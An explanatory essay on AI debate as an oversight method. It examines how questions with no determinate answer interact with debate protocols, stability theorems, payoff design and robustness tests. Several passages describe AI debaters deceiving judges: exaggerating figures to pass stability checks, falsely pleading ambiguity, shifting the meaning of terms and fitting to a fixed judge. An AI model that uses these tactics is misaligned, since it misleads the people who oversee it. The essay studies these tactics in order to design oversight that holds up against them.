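An honest debater who wins only 3/5 of the time still loses often. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention the usual remedy, which is to repeat the debate and take the majority outcome. The table shows how often the majority outcome is "yes", assuming the runs are independent.

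| Chance that one run says "yes" | Majority of 101 runs | Majority of 1,001 runs | Majority of 10,001 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 34% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 58% | 74% | 98% |
| 52% | 66% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Taking the majority answer over repeated runs turns a modest advantage into near certainty, which is what we want for a question that the theorem covers. But it amplifies a 52% split in the same way. With 1,001 runs, the majority answer is "yes" about 90% of the time, and with 10,001 runs it is almost always "yes", whereas an exactly even split leaves the chance at 50% however many runs there are.

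A user who receives only the majority answer can't tell whether each run had a 52% or a 95% chance of giving that answer. Repeating the whole procedure won't help much, since it will usually give the same answer. A minor change can also reverse the result. If a different group of raters lowers the chance of a "yes" from 52% to 48%, the majority of 10,001 runs changes from a nearly certain "yes" to a nearly certain "no". Reporting the count along with the answer would let the user see when a result is close, such as 521 to 480 in 1,001 runs.

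### Arguments that survive small errors

Doubly-efficient debate requires the debaters to write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate in 2025 so that debaters could examine only a small part of a much larger argument without letting an obfuscated argument win. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is "yes".
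2. Alice breaks the question into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true.
3. Bob's new estimates imply a probability for the original claim. Alice gains if she correctly says whether his earlier estimate was too high or too low by comparison.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat the last two steps for it. At the end, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

Bob never has to find a flaw in Alice's argument. Suppose the argument depends on 1,024 subclaims all being true, and one is false. Bob can assign each one a 1/1,024 chance of being false. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she can't point to a badly wrong estimate, and she gains very little.

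Unfortunately, Bob can treat a sound argument of the same shape in the same way. His doubts about the individual subclaims are tiny, but together they are enough to cast doubt on the conclusion. The theorem therefore promises success to an honest prover only if her argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion survives small errors in its supporting claims. To make this precise, let $\varepsilon$ be the largest probability that any single supporting answer is wrong. An argument is $\rho$-stable if

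$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

however the errors are related to one another. A low $\rho$ means a stable argument. If 1,024 subclaims all have to be true, $\rho$ is 1,024. If two thirds of all studies support a drug and a majority is enough, $\rho$ is only 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. An earlier version of the paper used a different definition of stability, which led to an error in the main theorem, and a revision in July 2026 corrected it.

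The theorem also covers only questions for which there is either an argument for "yes" that human judges would accept after checking every step, or such an argument for "no", but not both. It excludes "Is Cindy the best student?" if judges would accept both the argument from marks and the argument from improvement. It may also exclude "Is a man of 1.8 metres tall?" because neither side has a good enough argument.

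An honest prover with a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of times the debaters break a claim down. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 2$, that is 1/64. If Alice's average payoff in training stays below this threshold, the designer knows that something is wrong. Alice may be giving wrong answers, or she may have correct answers without stable arguments for them, and the low payoff doesn't show which. The protocol rejects true but unstable arguments on purpose because it can't distinguish them from false ones, so a low payoff for "yes" doesn't establish that the answer is "no".

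The guarantee holds on average over many questions and allows few of them to be indeterminate. With the same $\rho$ and $d$, a corollary guarantees that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly if at most about one question in 6,400 lacks a stable argument and the debaters know the answers to the subclaims about as reliably. Training might still work with more exceptions, but the corollary wouldn't guarantee it.

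### Two thirds of the papers, or 50 out of 99

Li and colleagues make stability a rule of the game. Their guarantee applies to each question separately instead of on average. Before the debate, everyone agrees how the answers to subclaims combine, for instance by majority. Then:

1. Alice answers "yes" or "no", breaks the question into subclaims and answers each of them. Her answers must add up to her original answer, or she loses.
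2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above a fixed limit, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and they repeat the process for that subclaim.
4. At the last level a human answers the chosen subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches.

The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from computer science that captures the same property as $\rho$ in prover-estimator debate. Bob can calculate it without knowing which subclaims are false.

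Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most published papers on a topic support it. If Alice says two thirds of the papers do, Bob only has to check a few of the papers she lists as supporting it. If she says 50 out of 99 do, a single wrongly listed paper would overturn her conclusion, so Bob may have to check all 50. The table gives the numbers for 99 papers.

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | How many must be wrong to overturn the majority | Sensitivity | Bob's chance of picking a wrong one if the majority is false |
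|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | at least 18% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | at least 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |

Now suppose that exactly 50 papers support the claim and that the limit on sensitivity is 4. If Alice defends "Most papers support it" and reports the papers accurately, she loses at once because her sensitivity is 50. If she defends "Most papers don't support it", an accurate list contradicts her, and misreporting one paper to get the majority she needs makes her sensitivity 50 again. So unless she can find a more stable argument, she loses whether she defends the statement or its negation.

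Alice can, however, pass the stability check by exaggerating. She could say that 66 papers support the claim when only 50 do. Bob would then pick one of the 16 false entries with probability 16/66, or 24%, so she would survive a single debate 76% of the time, while an accurate list would certainly lose. Exaggerating for the opposite side requires 17 false entries and works 74% of the time. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is Alice's best strategy when she has a stable argument, but on a nearly balanced question she may not have one.

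Repetition removes the advantage of exaggerating. If Alice has to win 20 debates in a row, her chance of winning them all is under 1%, whichever side she argues. The theorem already relies on repeated debates, because Bob may miss even a large lie in a single one.

Bob wins all these debates without having to say how many papers support the claim. Most papers do support it, 50 out of 99, so a user would be wrong to conclude otherwise because Alice lost when defending "Most papers support it". To discover that both sides fail, the designer has to make Alice defend each in turn.

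No change to the rules would make it possible to check such close questions with only a few human judgments. Li and colleagues prove that if human judgment is a black box, which the debaters and judge can consult only by asking it questions, the number of human judgments needed to reach the right answer is roughly proportional to $\rho^d$. With two levels of subclaims ($d = 2$) and a sensitivity of 50 at each ($\rho = 50$), being right 90% of the time takes at least 2,000 judgments. With a sensitivity of 4, the minimum is 13. The difficulty lies in the checking, which can take many judgments even when the answer is a plain fact.

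### When a few changed answers flip the result

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reaches a similar condition without a second debater. A single AI system proves to a verifier that it has carried out a computation correctly, where some steps depend on human judgment. The verifier can ask people about only a few of those steps.

This works if the computation is robust, meaning that changing a small fraction of the human answers doesn't change its result. If a false result would require more than 10% of the answers to be wrong, 44 random checks will find a wrong answer at least 99% of the time. If a single wrong answer could change the result, the verifier would have to check nearly all of them.

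Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes. They call an output "not very meaningful" if changing a few human answers would flip it. That judgment goes further than their theorem. In their mathematics, the correct output is whatever the computation produces from the actual human answers, so a "yes" based on 50 votes to 49 is correct but fragile, and the theorem doesn't cover it. Their definition requires robustness on every possible input, so one closely split question puts the whole computation outside the theorem.

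They suggest making a task more robust by rephrasing the question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps when people make independent mistakes. If each rater reads a paper correctly 80% of the time, the majority of 11 raters is right about 99% of the time. But if the question is whether marks matter more than improvement, and 80% of people think they do, the majority of 11 will also say "marks" about 99% of the time. That consistency shows only that the preference is common.

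### Is instability a sign of a missing answer?

A designer can't reliably use the stability of a verdict to tell whether a question is determinate, because verdicts can be unstable on determinate questions and stable on indeterminate ones.

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **Determinate answer** | Do most of the 99 papers support the claim, when 66 do? | Do most of the 99 papers support it, when 50 do? |
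| **No determinate answer** | Who is the best student, once the judge has adopted a definition? | Is a man tall, when 50 out of 99 speakers say that he is? |

A mathematical proof is a clearer example of an unstable argument for a determinate answer. A proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps has a sensitivity of 1,000, but that doesn't make the theorem any less true. The hidden lamps are another example, since switching any one of them changes the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and keep prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

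A verdict can be stable even when the question has no determinate answer. Suppose Cindy and Betty take 11 subjects. Cindy has the higher mark in nine, and Betty has improved more in nine. Alice could argue that Cindy is best because she has higher marks in most subjects. Four of the nine results would have to be wrong to overturn this, so the sensitivity is 9/4, well below the limit of 4. But the argument that Betty is best because she has improved more in most subjects has the same sensitivity. If the judge will accept either definition of "best", Alice can win with either student, whereas on the nearly balanced question about papers she lost with either answer.

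Li and colleagues' theorem excludes this case because it requires the rule for combining subclaims to give the correct answer, and the two definitions give different answers. A designer could meet the requirement by choosing marks as the definition in advance. Cindy would then win every time, and no small error would change the result, but only because the designer had chosen the definition.

Instability is still worth investigating, and a designer can start by checking what would flip the verdict. If the verdict depends on one paper out of 99, flipping it would mean that someone had misread that paper, and rereading it would settle the matter. If it depends on whether one speaker out of 99 calls a 1.8-metre man "tall", that speaker could change their mind without having made a mistake, and asking more speakers would only measure the split more precisely.

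## Changing the rules so that "no determinate answer" can win

An honest debater who thinks that a man of 1.8 metres is a borderline case can win only if the rules let it say so, and in current experiments they often don't. Carro and colleagues told each debater that it was "not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement". Kenton and colleagues' prompt gave the judge only two outcomes, a win for Alice if her answer is correct and a win for Bob if it isn't. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models had to answer moral questions with one of five labels and could express doubt only in the accompanying explanation. A designer who expects indeterminate questions has to relax such rules.

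### Pleading ignorance

Irving and colleagues proposed telling the judge to reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully argues that its ignorance is justified. If admitting ignorance were enough, a debater could earn the reward by answering "I don't know" to every question.

Their clearest example is a board game that may run too long. Suppose the debaters have 100 moves to establish who wins under perfect play, and Alice says that 100 moves won't settle it. The debaters then play the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her. If he can't, she has shown that the result depends on longer lines of play. The existence of long lines isn't enough to support a claim like Alice's. In another of their examples, a game tree contains a line too deep for the debaters to reach, but one player can prove the disputed claim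 without using that line, so the answer that the debate can't settle it fails.

The board game has a determinate answer that is too hard to find. In the vacation question, Alice says that Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar to compare. Irving and colleagues would have Bob respond by looking for an advantage of Bali that Alice can't offset with an incomparable advantage of Alaska. That exchange has no equivalent of counting to 100, because the judge decides which advantages are incomparable.

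The critic who came up with the example of the animal that is genetically a cat objected that the vacation question has too many right answers, not too few. If Alice expects Bali to sound more convincing than Alaska, she can argue that the question is ambiguous, and Bob will argue that it isn't. Most questions are partly ambiguous, so both will have something to argue, and the new option gives them one more thing to manipulate the judge about.

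One commenter suggested letting a debater answer that the traveller could be convinced of either destination. This is a factual claim about the traveller, but a single debate is a poor test of it, because someone who has just heard a convincing case for Alaska may not believe that the case for Bali would have worked as well. Another commenter suggested adding a third AI that privately predicts which destination the traveller will choose, given which case comes first. If its predictions are accurate over many debates and depend heavily on the order, the user has good reason not to rely on the verdict.

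A third commenter pointed out that some questions only look ambiguous. Someone who has never heard of integration might deny that the area of a circle can be measured in a principled way, and Bob might similarly produce a theory of fun that settles the choice. The commenter conceded that this would not remove the incentive to manipulate, and thought it extremely dangerous to let AIs routinely explain to people how to think about a question.

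The game-tree example suggests a narrower rule, which could require Alice to name two acceptable readings of the question that lead to different answers. Although "tall" is vague, she couldn't do this for a man of 2.1 metres, who is tall on every acceptable reading. For options on a par, the rule could require her to name a small improvement, such as a $50 discount, that doesn't settle the choice. Bob would win by showing that her two readings lead to the same answer or that one of them is far-fetched. The judge would still have to decide what is far-fetched, so the critic's objection would apply, but to a smaller dispute.

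### The more-than-half condition

When debaters choose their own answers, "no determinate answer" (the plea) competes like any other. If the plea beats each rival more than half the time, it is a Condorcet winner, and optimal debaters always give it. The new rule therefore works only if the judge prefers the plea more than half the time on indeterminate questions and less than half the time on determinate ones.

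Suppose one definite answer beats all the others and is also the hardest for the plea to beat. On a determinate question, this is the correct answer. The table compares three made-up judges choosing between that answer and the plea. The fourth column assumes half the questions are indeterminate.

| Judge | Picks the plea on indeterminate questions | Picks the plea on determinate questions | Judge is right | What optimal debaters answer |
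|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 55% | 67.5% | Always the plea |
| Strict | 45% | 5% | 70% | Always a definite answer |
| Even-handed | 60% | 40% | 60% | The plea on indeterminate questions, the correct answer on the rest |

The even-handed judge is right least often, but it is the only judge whose debaters always answer correctly. The lenient judge can tell determinate questions from indeterminate ones quite well, but "no determinate answer" still wins 55% of the time on determinate questions. That is enough to make optimal debaters give that answer every time, even to arithmetic questions.

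A designer would soon notice that the lenient judge's debaters were useless, but the strict judge's debaters would look fine. Irving and colleagues make a similar point about admitting ignorance. We would know if Alice admitted it too often, but perhaps not if she failed to admit it when she should and Bob couldn't win by pointing that out.

The plea of "no determinate answer" also has to beat every rival. If it beats Alaska 60% of the time, Alaska beats Bali 60% of the time, and Bali beats the plea 60% of the time, optimal debaters choose each of the three answers a third of the time.

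In *Writeup*, an account of debate experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give a general version of the condition: optimal play is honest if the judge prefers honesty to every dishonest strategy more than half the time. They told judges to assume that exactly one debater was honest, and reasoned that a judge's behaviour when both debaters lie doesn't matter because it doesn't change optimal play. But this reasoning requires an honest option. If the rules allow only "Alaska" and "Bali" and neither is better, both debaters are defending something untrue, and the judge's behaviour in that situation determines who wins.

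Some evidence suggests that judges will be too lenient once debaters have practised. The physics problems in those experiments were supposed to have clear answers, yet dishonest debaters sometimes avoided awkward questions by claiming they were underspecified. Competitive debating between people has drifted in a similar direction. In a discussion under *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), a former competitor says that debaters in the most intensely optimised formats often don't debate the announced topic.

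The judge doesn't usually learn to resist the plea of "no determinate answer". *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (2026) explains that debate training updates the debaters and leaves the judge fixed. A judge who accepts the plea on 45% of determinate questions before training may accept it on 55% afterwards, because the debaters have found better ways to argue for it. Adding rounds may help, since *Debate with self play best of n optimization* found that optimising against a judge could overfit to it and that longer debates reduced the problem, though on coding, puzzle and proof tasks.

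A designer can also correct a lenient judge by changing the payoffs. Let a winning plea earn $w$ points and leave its opponent $1-w$, while any other win still earns one point. If the judge picks the plea with probability $r$, it earns $wr$ on average, and debaters choose it only if $wr > 1/2$. With $w = 0.7$, the lenient judge's figures become

$$0.7 \times 0.90 = 0.63 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.7 \times 0.55 = 0.385,$$

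so optimal debaters plead only on indeterminate questions. Any $w$ between 0.56 and 0.90 would do. The strict judge needs a bonus for the plea instead. To choose $w$, the designer has to know both of the judge's rates. The rate on determinate questions is easy to measure with problems whose answers are known, but the other one takes a set of questions that the designer is confident have no answer.

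### Better answers and fixed meanings

Barnes and Christiano had the judge decide which answer is better, not which is true, so that "France has no king" could beat both "yes" and "no". The same rule applies within an argument, where each debater may offer an alternative to the other's answer to any subquestion. In a debate about immigration policy, Bob could accept Alice's figures on incomes and replace only her answer to "Do incomes matter more than reuniting families?" with "Neither matters more."

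Under the 2019 rules, the judge decides whether a claim is more accurate and helpful with an objection attached than without. Alice may concede an objection, which then becomes part of her argument. This could turn "Bali is better" into "Bali is better for someone who likes heat", which is a good answer to a question that depends on standards.

Barnes and Christiano also deal with arguments that mislead even though every statement in them is true. Alice might describe Bali's beaches and temples accurately, leaving Bob no false statement to attack. He can instead turn to an extra question that is always available, which of the two answers is better given everything said in the round, and argue that beaches and temples don't make Bali the better trip.

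Judging answers by which is "better" suits questions that have a false presupposition or whose answer depends on the standard used, because a more careful answer is available and is usually more useful too. It is riskier when the options are on a par, because a traveller who has to book something may find "Bali" more helpful than "neither is better", even though only the second is true.

Cross-examination lets Bob question saved copies of Alice, so in the iceberg debate she can't safely switch between meaning the ice alone and meaning the ice with its air bubble. If the copies agree on a meaning, Bob attacks whichever step fails under it, and if they disagree, he shows the judge the contradiction. He may ask roughly ten times and choose which answer to show.

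The method also discourages evasion. If a copy of Alice replies that it isn't really correct to call some claim true or false, Barnes and colleagues would let Bob quote this reply whenever she relies on the claim. So Alice may call a claim indeterminate, but she can't then use it in her argument. Prover-estimator debate lacks this protection. UK AISI notes in its safety case sketch that a debater in that protocol might define one term differently in different subclaims without the judge catching it.

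Even if Alice sticks to one meaning of "tall", though, a man of 1.8 metres is still a borderline case.

Debaters in the physics experiments were sometimes unsure what a problem meant, so Barnes and Christiano let them ask a **question-definer**, a person who ruled on the problem's wording. The question-definer could read similar problems but saw neither the debate nor the answer, and knew about as much physics as the judge. These limits keep the rulings from favouring one side.

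This suits underspecified questions if the asker had an intention that can be discovered. A traveller can say whether they meant a winter trip. But if they have never considered how to weigh wilderness against temples, a ruling on that would be a new decision, and a question-definer other than the traveller would be making it for them.

Some gaps in a question only become visible when someone argues for the other answer. While constructing dishonest arguments, Barnes and colleagues found that several physics questions were underspecified, because there was a reasonable case for the supposedly wrong answer. A designer can do the same with little effort by having someone write the best case for each answer before the debate and then rewording the question.

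### Probabilities, ties and partial credit

A debater should be able to say how unsure it is, but under win-or-lose rewards it can lose the debate by doing so. In Barnes and Christiano's example, the honest probability of a claim is 98%, and a dishonest debater says 99.99%. The claim turns out to be true 98% of the time, and each time the dishonest debater wins because its estimate looks slightly better.

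Their remedy is a proper scoring rule, which gives a debater its highest expected score for stating its real probability. With a logarithmic rule, the dishonest debater's average advantage is

$$0.98\ln\frac{0.9999}{0.98} + 0.02\ln\frac{0.0001}{0.02} \approx 0.020 - 0.106 = -0.086.$$

It gains a little when the claim is true and loses heavily when it is false, so it does worse overall.

Scoring rules suit questions whose answers are hard to find or whose evidence is hidden, because an outcome exists even if nobody knows it yet. An indeterminate question has no outcome to score against. If debaters are scored against the judge's verdict instead, they learn to predict the judge. For the ambiguous animal, they would say "65% cat" to Carol and "35% cat" to Dan. Those numbers accurately forecast each judge's verdict, but a user could easily read them as the probability that the animal is a cat.

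A single probability of 50% could describe either a coin toss whose result no one has seen or a man who is a borderline case of "tall". Separate probabilities for "yes", "no" and "neither" would distinguish the two cases, since the coin toss gets 50%, 50% and 0%, and the man gets 0%, 0% and 100%. To score these answers, someone still has to decide when "neither" is correct.

A simpler change is to let the judge declare a draw and give each debater half a point. This helps a user who reads the verdict, but it doesn't teach debaters to say that the question has no determinate answer. If the judge declares a draw between every pair of answers, then "Alaska", "Bali" and "no determinate answer" all get half a point, and training doesn't favour any of them. A user who reads only the debaters' answers may still see a confident "Bali".

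Allowing draws also rewards debaters for creating confusion. Suppose a draw is worth half a point, and Alice is defending a false answer that would normally win 20% of the time. If she can force a draw in 60% of debates by making everything sound uncertain, and loses the rest, she averages 0.3 points instead of 0.2. Giving each side only 0.3 points for a draw would cut her average to 0.18, less than she gets without forcing draws. But the debaters' scores would no longer always add up to one, so the game would not be zero-sum and the minimax theorem would not apply.

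Partial credit avoids that problem. Carol could give "cat" 0.65 points and "dog" 0.35 in every debate, instead of naming "cat" the winner 65% of the time. Average payoffs and optimal play stay the same, but one debate now reveals the split, which took many under the old rule. Debaters who choose their own answers would still both say "cat" to her.

### Debating under a stated standard

Adding a standard can make an indeterminate question determinate, as when "Who is the best student?" becomes "Who is the best student, judged by marks?" This works when the answer depends on which standard is used, and also when a term is vague, if the asker is happy to set a cut-off. The asker or designer should choose the standard before the debate, because a debater would choose whichever one made its own answer easiest to defend.

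*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a debate system built along these lines, for questions on which better reasoning could in principle defeat any position. The user chooses the adjudicator's standards from eight systems of logic and six of ethics, and sets how much each part counts. In the paper's experiments, these standards determined the overall direction of the debate. That influence would be hidden with an ordinary judge, but here the user can see it, change the standards and run the debate again.

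Their system also has agents list the definitions they use and give each a strength between 0 and 1. No claim that rests on a definition may be stronger than the definition. If Alice gives "the best student is the one with the highest marks" a strength of 0.5, no amount of evidence about Cindy's marks can raise a claim built on it above 0.5. Agents assign these numbers themselves and try to maximise the strength of their conclusions, so the limit depends on opponents attacking inflated values.

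Stating a standard doesn't make the adjudicator neutral about everything else. Giovannelli and Kent warn that a language model keeps values from its training even when the user sets the weight on ethics to zero.

The number of debates can grow quickly. For the two immigration policies, the asker might consider two groups of people, two time horizons and two ways of weighing incomes against families, which makes eight conditional questions. If the answer to all eight is the same policy, it doesn't depend on those choices. If not, the asker at least learns which choices change the answer. But the asker won't learn from any of the eight which standard is morally right.

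### Letting debaters report a disagreement

A debater has little reason to concede a point if it earns nothing by doing so, as the former competitor also remarks. Some protocols from 2026 drop the contest and either reward the models for working together or instruct them to. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with two models that have given different answers. At each turn, both models identify the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree, and then either keep their answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model judges the transcript.

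On 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, the judge was right 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate and 57.0% after reading separate arguments from the two models. The advantage was largest with weak judges and disappeared with stronger ones.

For an indeterminate question, the most useful result would isolate the crux of the disagreement, such as "We disagree only about whether marks matter more than improvement." The protocol allows this but rarely produces it. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted 605 of 607 agreed answers. Since the judge was right only 62.1% of the time, more than a third of those agreements must have been on a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an agreement trap.

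The models also can't introduce a new answer. If one starts with "Cindy" and the other with "Betty", they can end with Cindy, Betty or a disagreement, but not with "It depends on the definition." Adding that option would be easy, but it would need testing. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) points out that debates aimed at consensus implicitly reward agents for agreeing. Two models might therefore settle on "It depends" simply because neither objects to it.

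A reported disagreement also doesn't prove that a question has no determinate answer. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), groups of models answered 500 questions. They failed to produce a majority answer on 0.4% of them before debating and on 15.2% of the same questions after one round of standard debate. When the rules made every model name a ground for each claim, the figure after debate was 0.4%. A designer who treats disagreement as a sign of indeterminacy should therefore check that it existed before the debate.

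### Keeping such questions out

The simplest change is not to debate these questions at all. In UK AISI's sketch, which excludes value judgements, developers log and monitor the questions people ask to keep them within scope. A monitor can recognise "Is it wrong to eat meat?" fairly easily, but it may miss indeterminate questions that sound empirical, such as which of two research directions is more promising.

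Strict exclusion would also remove much of the work that people want help with. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), AI systems that do alignment research will have to reliably perform "fuzzy tasks", which people find hard to supervise. Some fuzzy tasks have a determinate answer, but a filter strict enough to block every task without one would probably block many of these too.

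A protocol can also return no answer after the debate has started. UK AISI's sketch notes that prover-estimator debate does so when an argument is unstable, but this misses indeterminate questions with stable arguments, such as the one about the best student.

The sketch also mentions letting debaters block particular claims that people are likely to get wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) develops this idea. Alice defends a statement and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may overwrite the human answers to at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of all questions. To stop him from adjusting his choices as the debate proceeds, a saved copy of Bob decides which answers to overwrite. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors in any such share.

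Irving designed the rule for human error, but it would also affect indeterminate questions. Suppose Alice's whole case for Cindy rests on people agreeing that marks matter more than improvement. Bob can overwrite that one answer, and Alice loses. If she argues for Betty instead, he can do the same. Neither student would then win under the protocol, and nobody would have to argue that the question has no answer.

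Bob could also defeat some correct answers this way. In the comments, Wei Dai asked what would happen if the answers relevant to a question were a tiny fraction of all possible answers. Bob could overwrite all of them, and Alice would lose unless she could prove her claim without human help. How one measures the share also matters. Irving warns that trained debaters may ask people strange questions, which could all fall within a small share of the questions people normally face.

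Dai also asked how anyone could choose $\varepsilon$ without knowing the true answers. Irving suggested paying for more accurate answers from larger, more expert teams, or raising $\varepsilon$ until the system stops being useful and then lowering it a little. The first method could measure how often people misread a research paper, but not how often they are wrong about whether marks matter more than improvement.

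## Testing whether a verdict reflects more than the judge

Changing the rules gives "no determinate answer" a chance to win, but a definite answer may still win when it shouldn't. Suppose the judge picks Cindy in the debate about the best student. A designer can rerun the debate under different conditions to find out why. If a fact about the students determined the verdict, Cindy should usually still win after a change unrelated to the students.

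### Five changes

| What the designer changes | Example | Likely cause if the winner changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sides | Bob defends Cindy and Alice defends Betty | One debater is more skilled |
| Turn order | Betty's defender now speaks last | The judge favours a position in the order |
| Wording | "Which student did best this year?" | The judge reacts to the phrasing, or the question is ambiguous |
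| Judge | A teacher who cares more about improvement | Judge-fitting |
| Training | Debaters trained from another model, or with other random numbers | Luck in training, or habits of the original model |

If the same judge picks a different winner when the sides, the order or the wording change, the verdict is probably a protocol artefact, a product of how the designer staged the debate. With judge-fitting, each judge keeps picking the same student through all three changes, but judges with different leanings pick different students.

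Combining the changes is better than trying each one separately, because a judge might follow the last speaker under one wording and not under another. Two assignments of sides, two turn orders, two wordings, four judges and three training runs make 96 combinations, which is few enough to run with AI judges.

Swapping sides can miss a bias that both debaters share. In their 2025 study of subjective questions, Carro and colleagues also found that models were more persuasive when they defended the stance they had taken before the debate. If Alice and Bob are copies of a model that gives the most weight to marks, whichever one defends Cindy may argue better, and Cindy will win both times. Repeating the debate with a different model could reveal this bias.

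The designer should pick judges who disagree before the debate and keep them from conferring, because a panel that confers will look more unanimous than its members were beforehand. In 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of one AI model read a debate and then discuss it. Judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, and judges in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

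### Stories with and without a culprit

A verdict may also change because the question is hard or the judge is careless. To rule out these explanations, the designer needs control questions, some with a known answer and some with no answer.

Fiction is a convenient source of questions with and without determinate answers. Suppose a vase breaks while Ann and Ben are alone in a house, and a neighbour sees Ann knock it over. The designer then deletes the neighbour, so that the rest of the story fits either culprit. Ann and Ben exist only in the story, so if the writer never decided who did it, there is no fact about who broke the vase. If the vase were real, deleting the evidence would only hide the answer. The judge would see the same text in both cases, so rerunning the debate can't distinguish a missing answer from a hidden one, and the designer has to examine the question to tell which it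 is.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and neither was supposed to add facts to the story. These debates would be easy to adapt, since removing the decisive clues would turn a story into a control with no answer. The payment would also have to change, because judges earned an extra 50 cents for identifying the culprit, and offering that bonus for a story with no answer would imply that it had one.

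It makes sense to run the open story both with and without the option "The story doesn't settle it". With the option, the designer learns how often the judge accepts this plea when it is correct, one of the two rates needed to set the payoff for pleading. Running it without the option shows which suspect the judge tends to choose when nothing favours either.

A judge who handles the broken vase well may still do badly with vague terms or options on a par. The controls should therefore include questions with the same kind of indeterminacy as the question of interest, such as a few borderline cases of "tall" if that question is vague.

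### A worked example with invented results

The numbers in this table are invented. Each is the percentage of 100 debates won by the first answer named in the row.

| Question | First run | Sides swapped | Order reversed | Reworded | Second judge | Retrained debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann or Ben, with the neighbour | 90 | 88 | 86 | 89 | 87 | 91 |
| Ann or Ben, without the neighbour | 71 | 69 | 66 | 70 | 34 | 72 |
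| Cindy or Betty | 73 | 74 | 70 | 72 | 29 | 71 |
| Alaska or Bali | 68 | 66 | 35 | 67 | 70 | 69 |

With 100 debates per cell, a difference of up to about 13 points could easily be chance.

In the rows for Cindy and the open story, the first answer wins about 70% of the time with the first judge and about 30% with the second, which suggests judge-fitting. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the difference, because the second judge identifies Ann 87% of the time when the story settles the matter.

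Alaska wins with both judges but loses when the order is reversed, so the result is a protocol artefact. The average over the two orders is 51.5%, so the first judge has almost no preference between the destinations. If only the last column of a row had changed, the likely cause would have been luck in training or the original model's habits.

None of these patterns could prove that a question has an answer. If both judges had strongly preferred marks to improvement, Cindy's row would have looked like the first one.

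### When judges disagree about facts

A verdict that reverses when the judge changes doesn't prove that the question has no answer either. In a 2026 study, Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic airliners. They instructed some AI judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and others to hold a false one. Reading a debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when it started with the true belief, but lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when it started with the false one. The debates moved these two groups of judges further apart, although every question had a correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, by contrast, rose from 3.5% to 20.2% when it started with the false belief.

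The choice of judge also mattered when the researchers did not assign beliefs. Debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the same as guessing at random between two answers. A designer who had tried only Gemma as the judge might have concluded that the questions had no answers.

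In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), debates made judges with opposing beliefs about COVID-19 more accurate. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% among the 34 judges with mainstream views and from 62.0% to 69.0% among the 34 sceptics. Overall accuracy was 70.1% after debates and 60.0% after advice from a single AI that argued for one side. The claims were controversial but had determinate answers. One was that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical masks.

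Two judges can be equally accurate without agreeing. If each is right about 70% of the claims, they may still disagree about as many as 60% of them. The designer should therefore compare their verdicts question by question.

The 2025 study by Carro and colleagues comes closest to testing questions without an answer, because it treated no stance as correct. The researchers varied the debaters, the sides and the order of the arguments, and collected 24 verdicts on each question from a single AI judge. On average, 84.5% of the verdicts on a question favoured the same stance. If the judge had tossed a coin each time, the more common stance would have received about 58%.

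They suggest, probably rightly, that the judge's prior beliefs explain much of this consistency. But they used only one judge, so they couldn't test whether another would have favoured the opposite stance just as consistently. Some of the dilemmas were also fairly clear-cut, and a moral realist would expect any sensible judge to answer those the same way every time.

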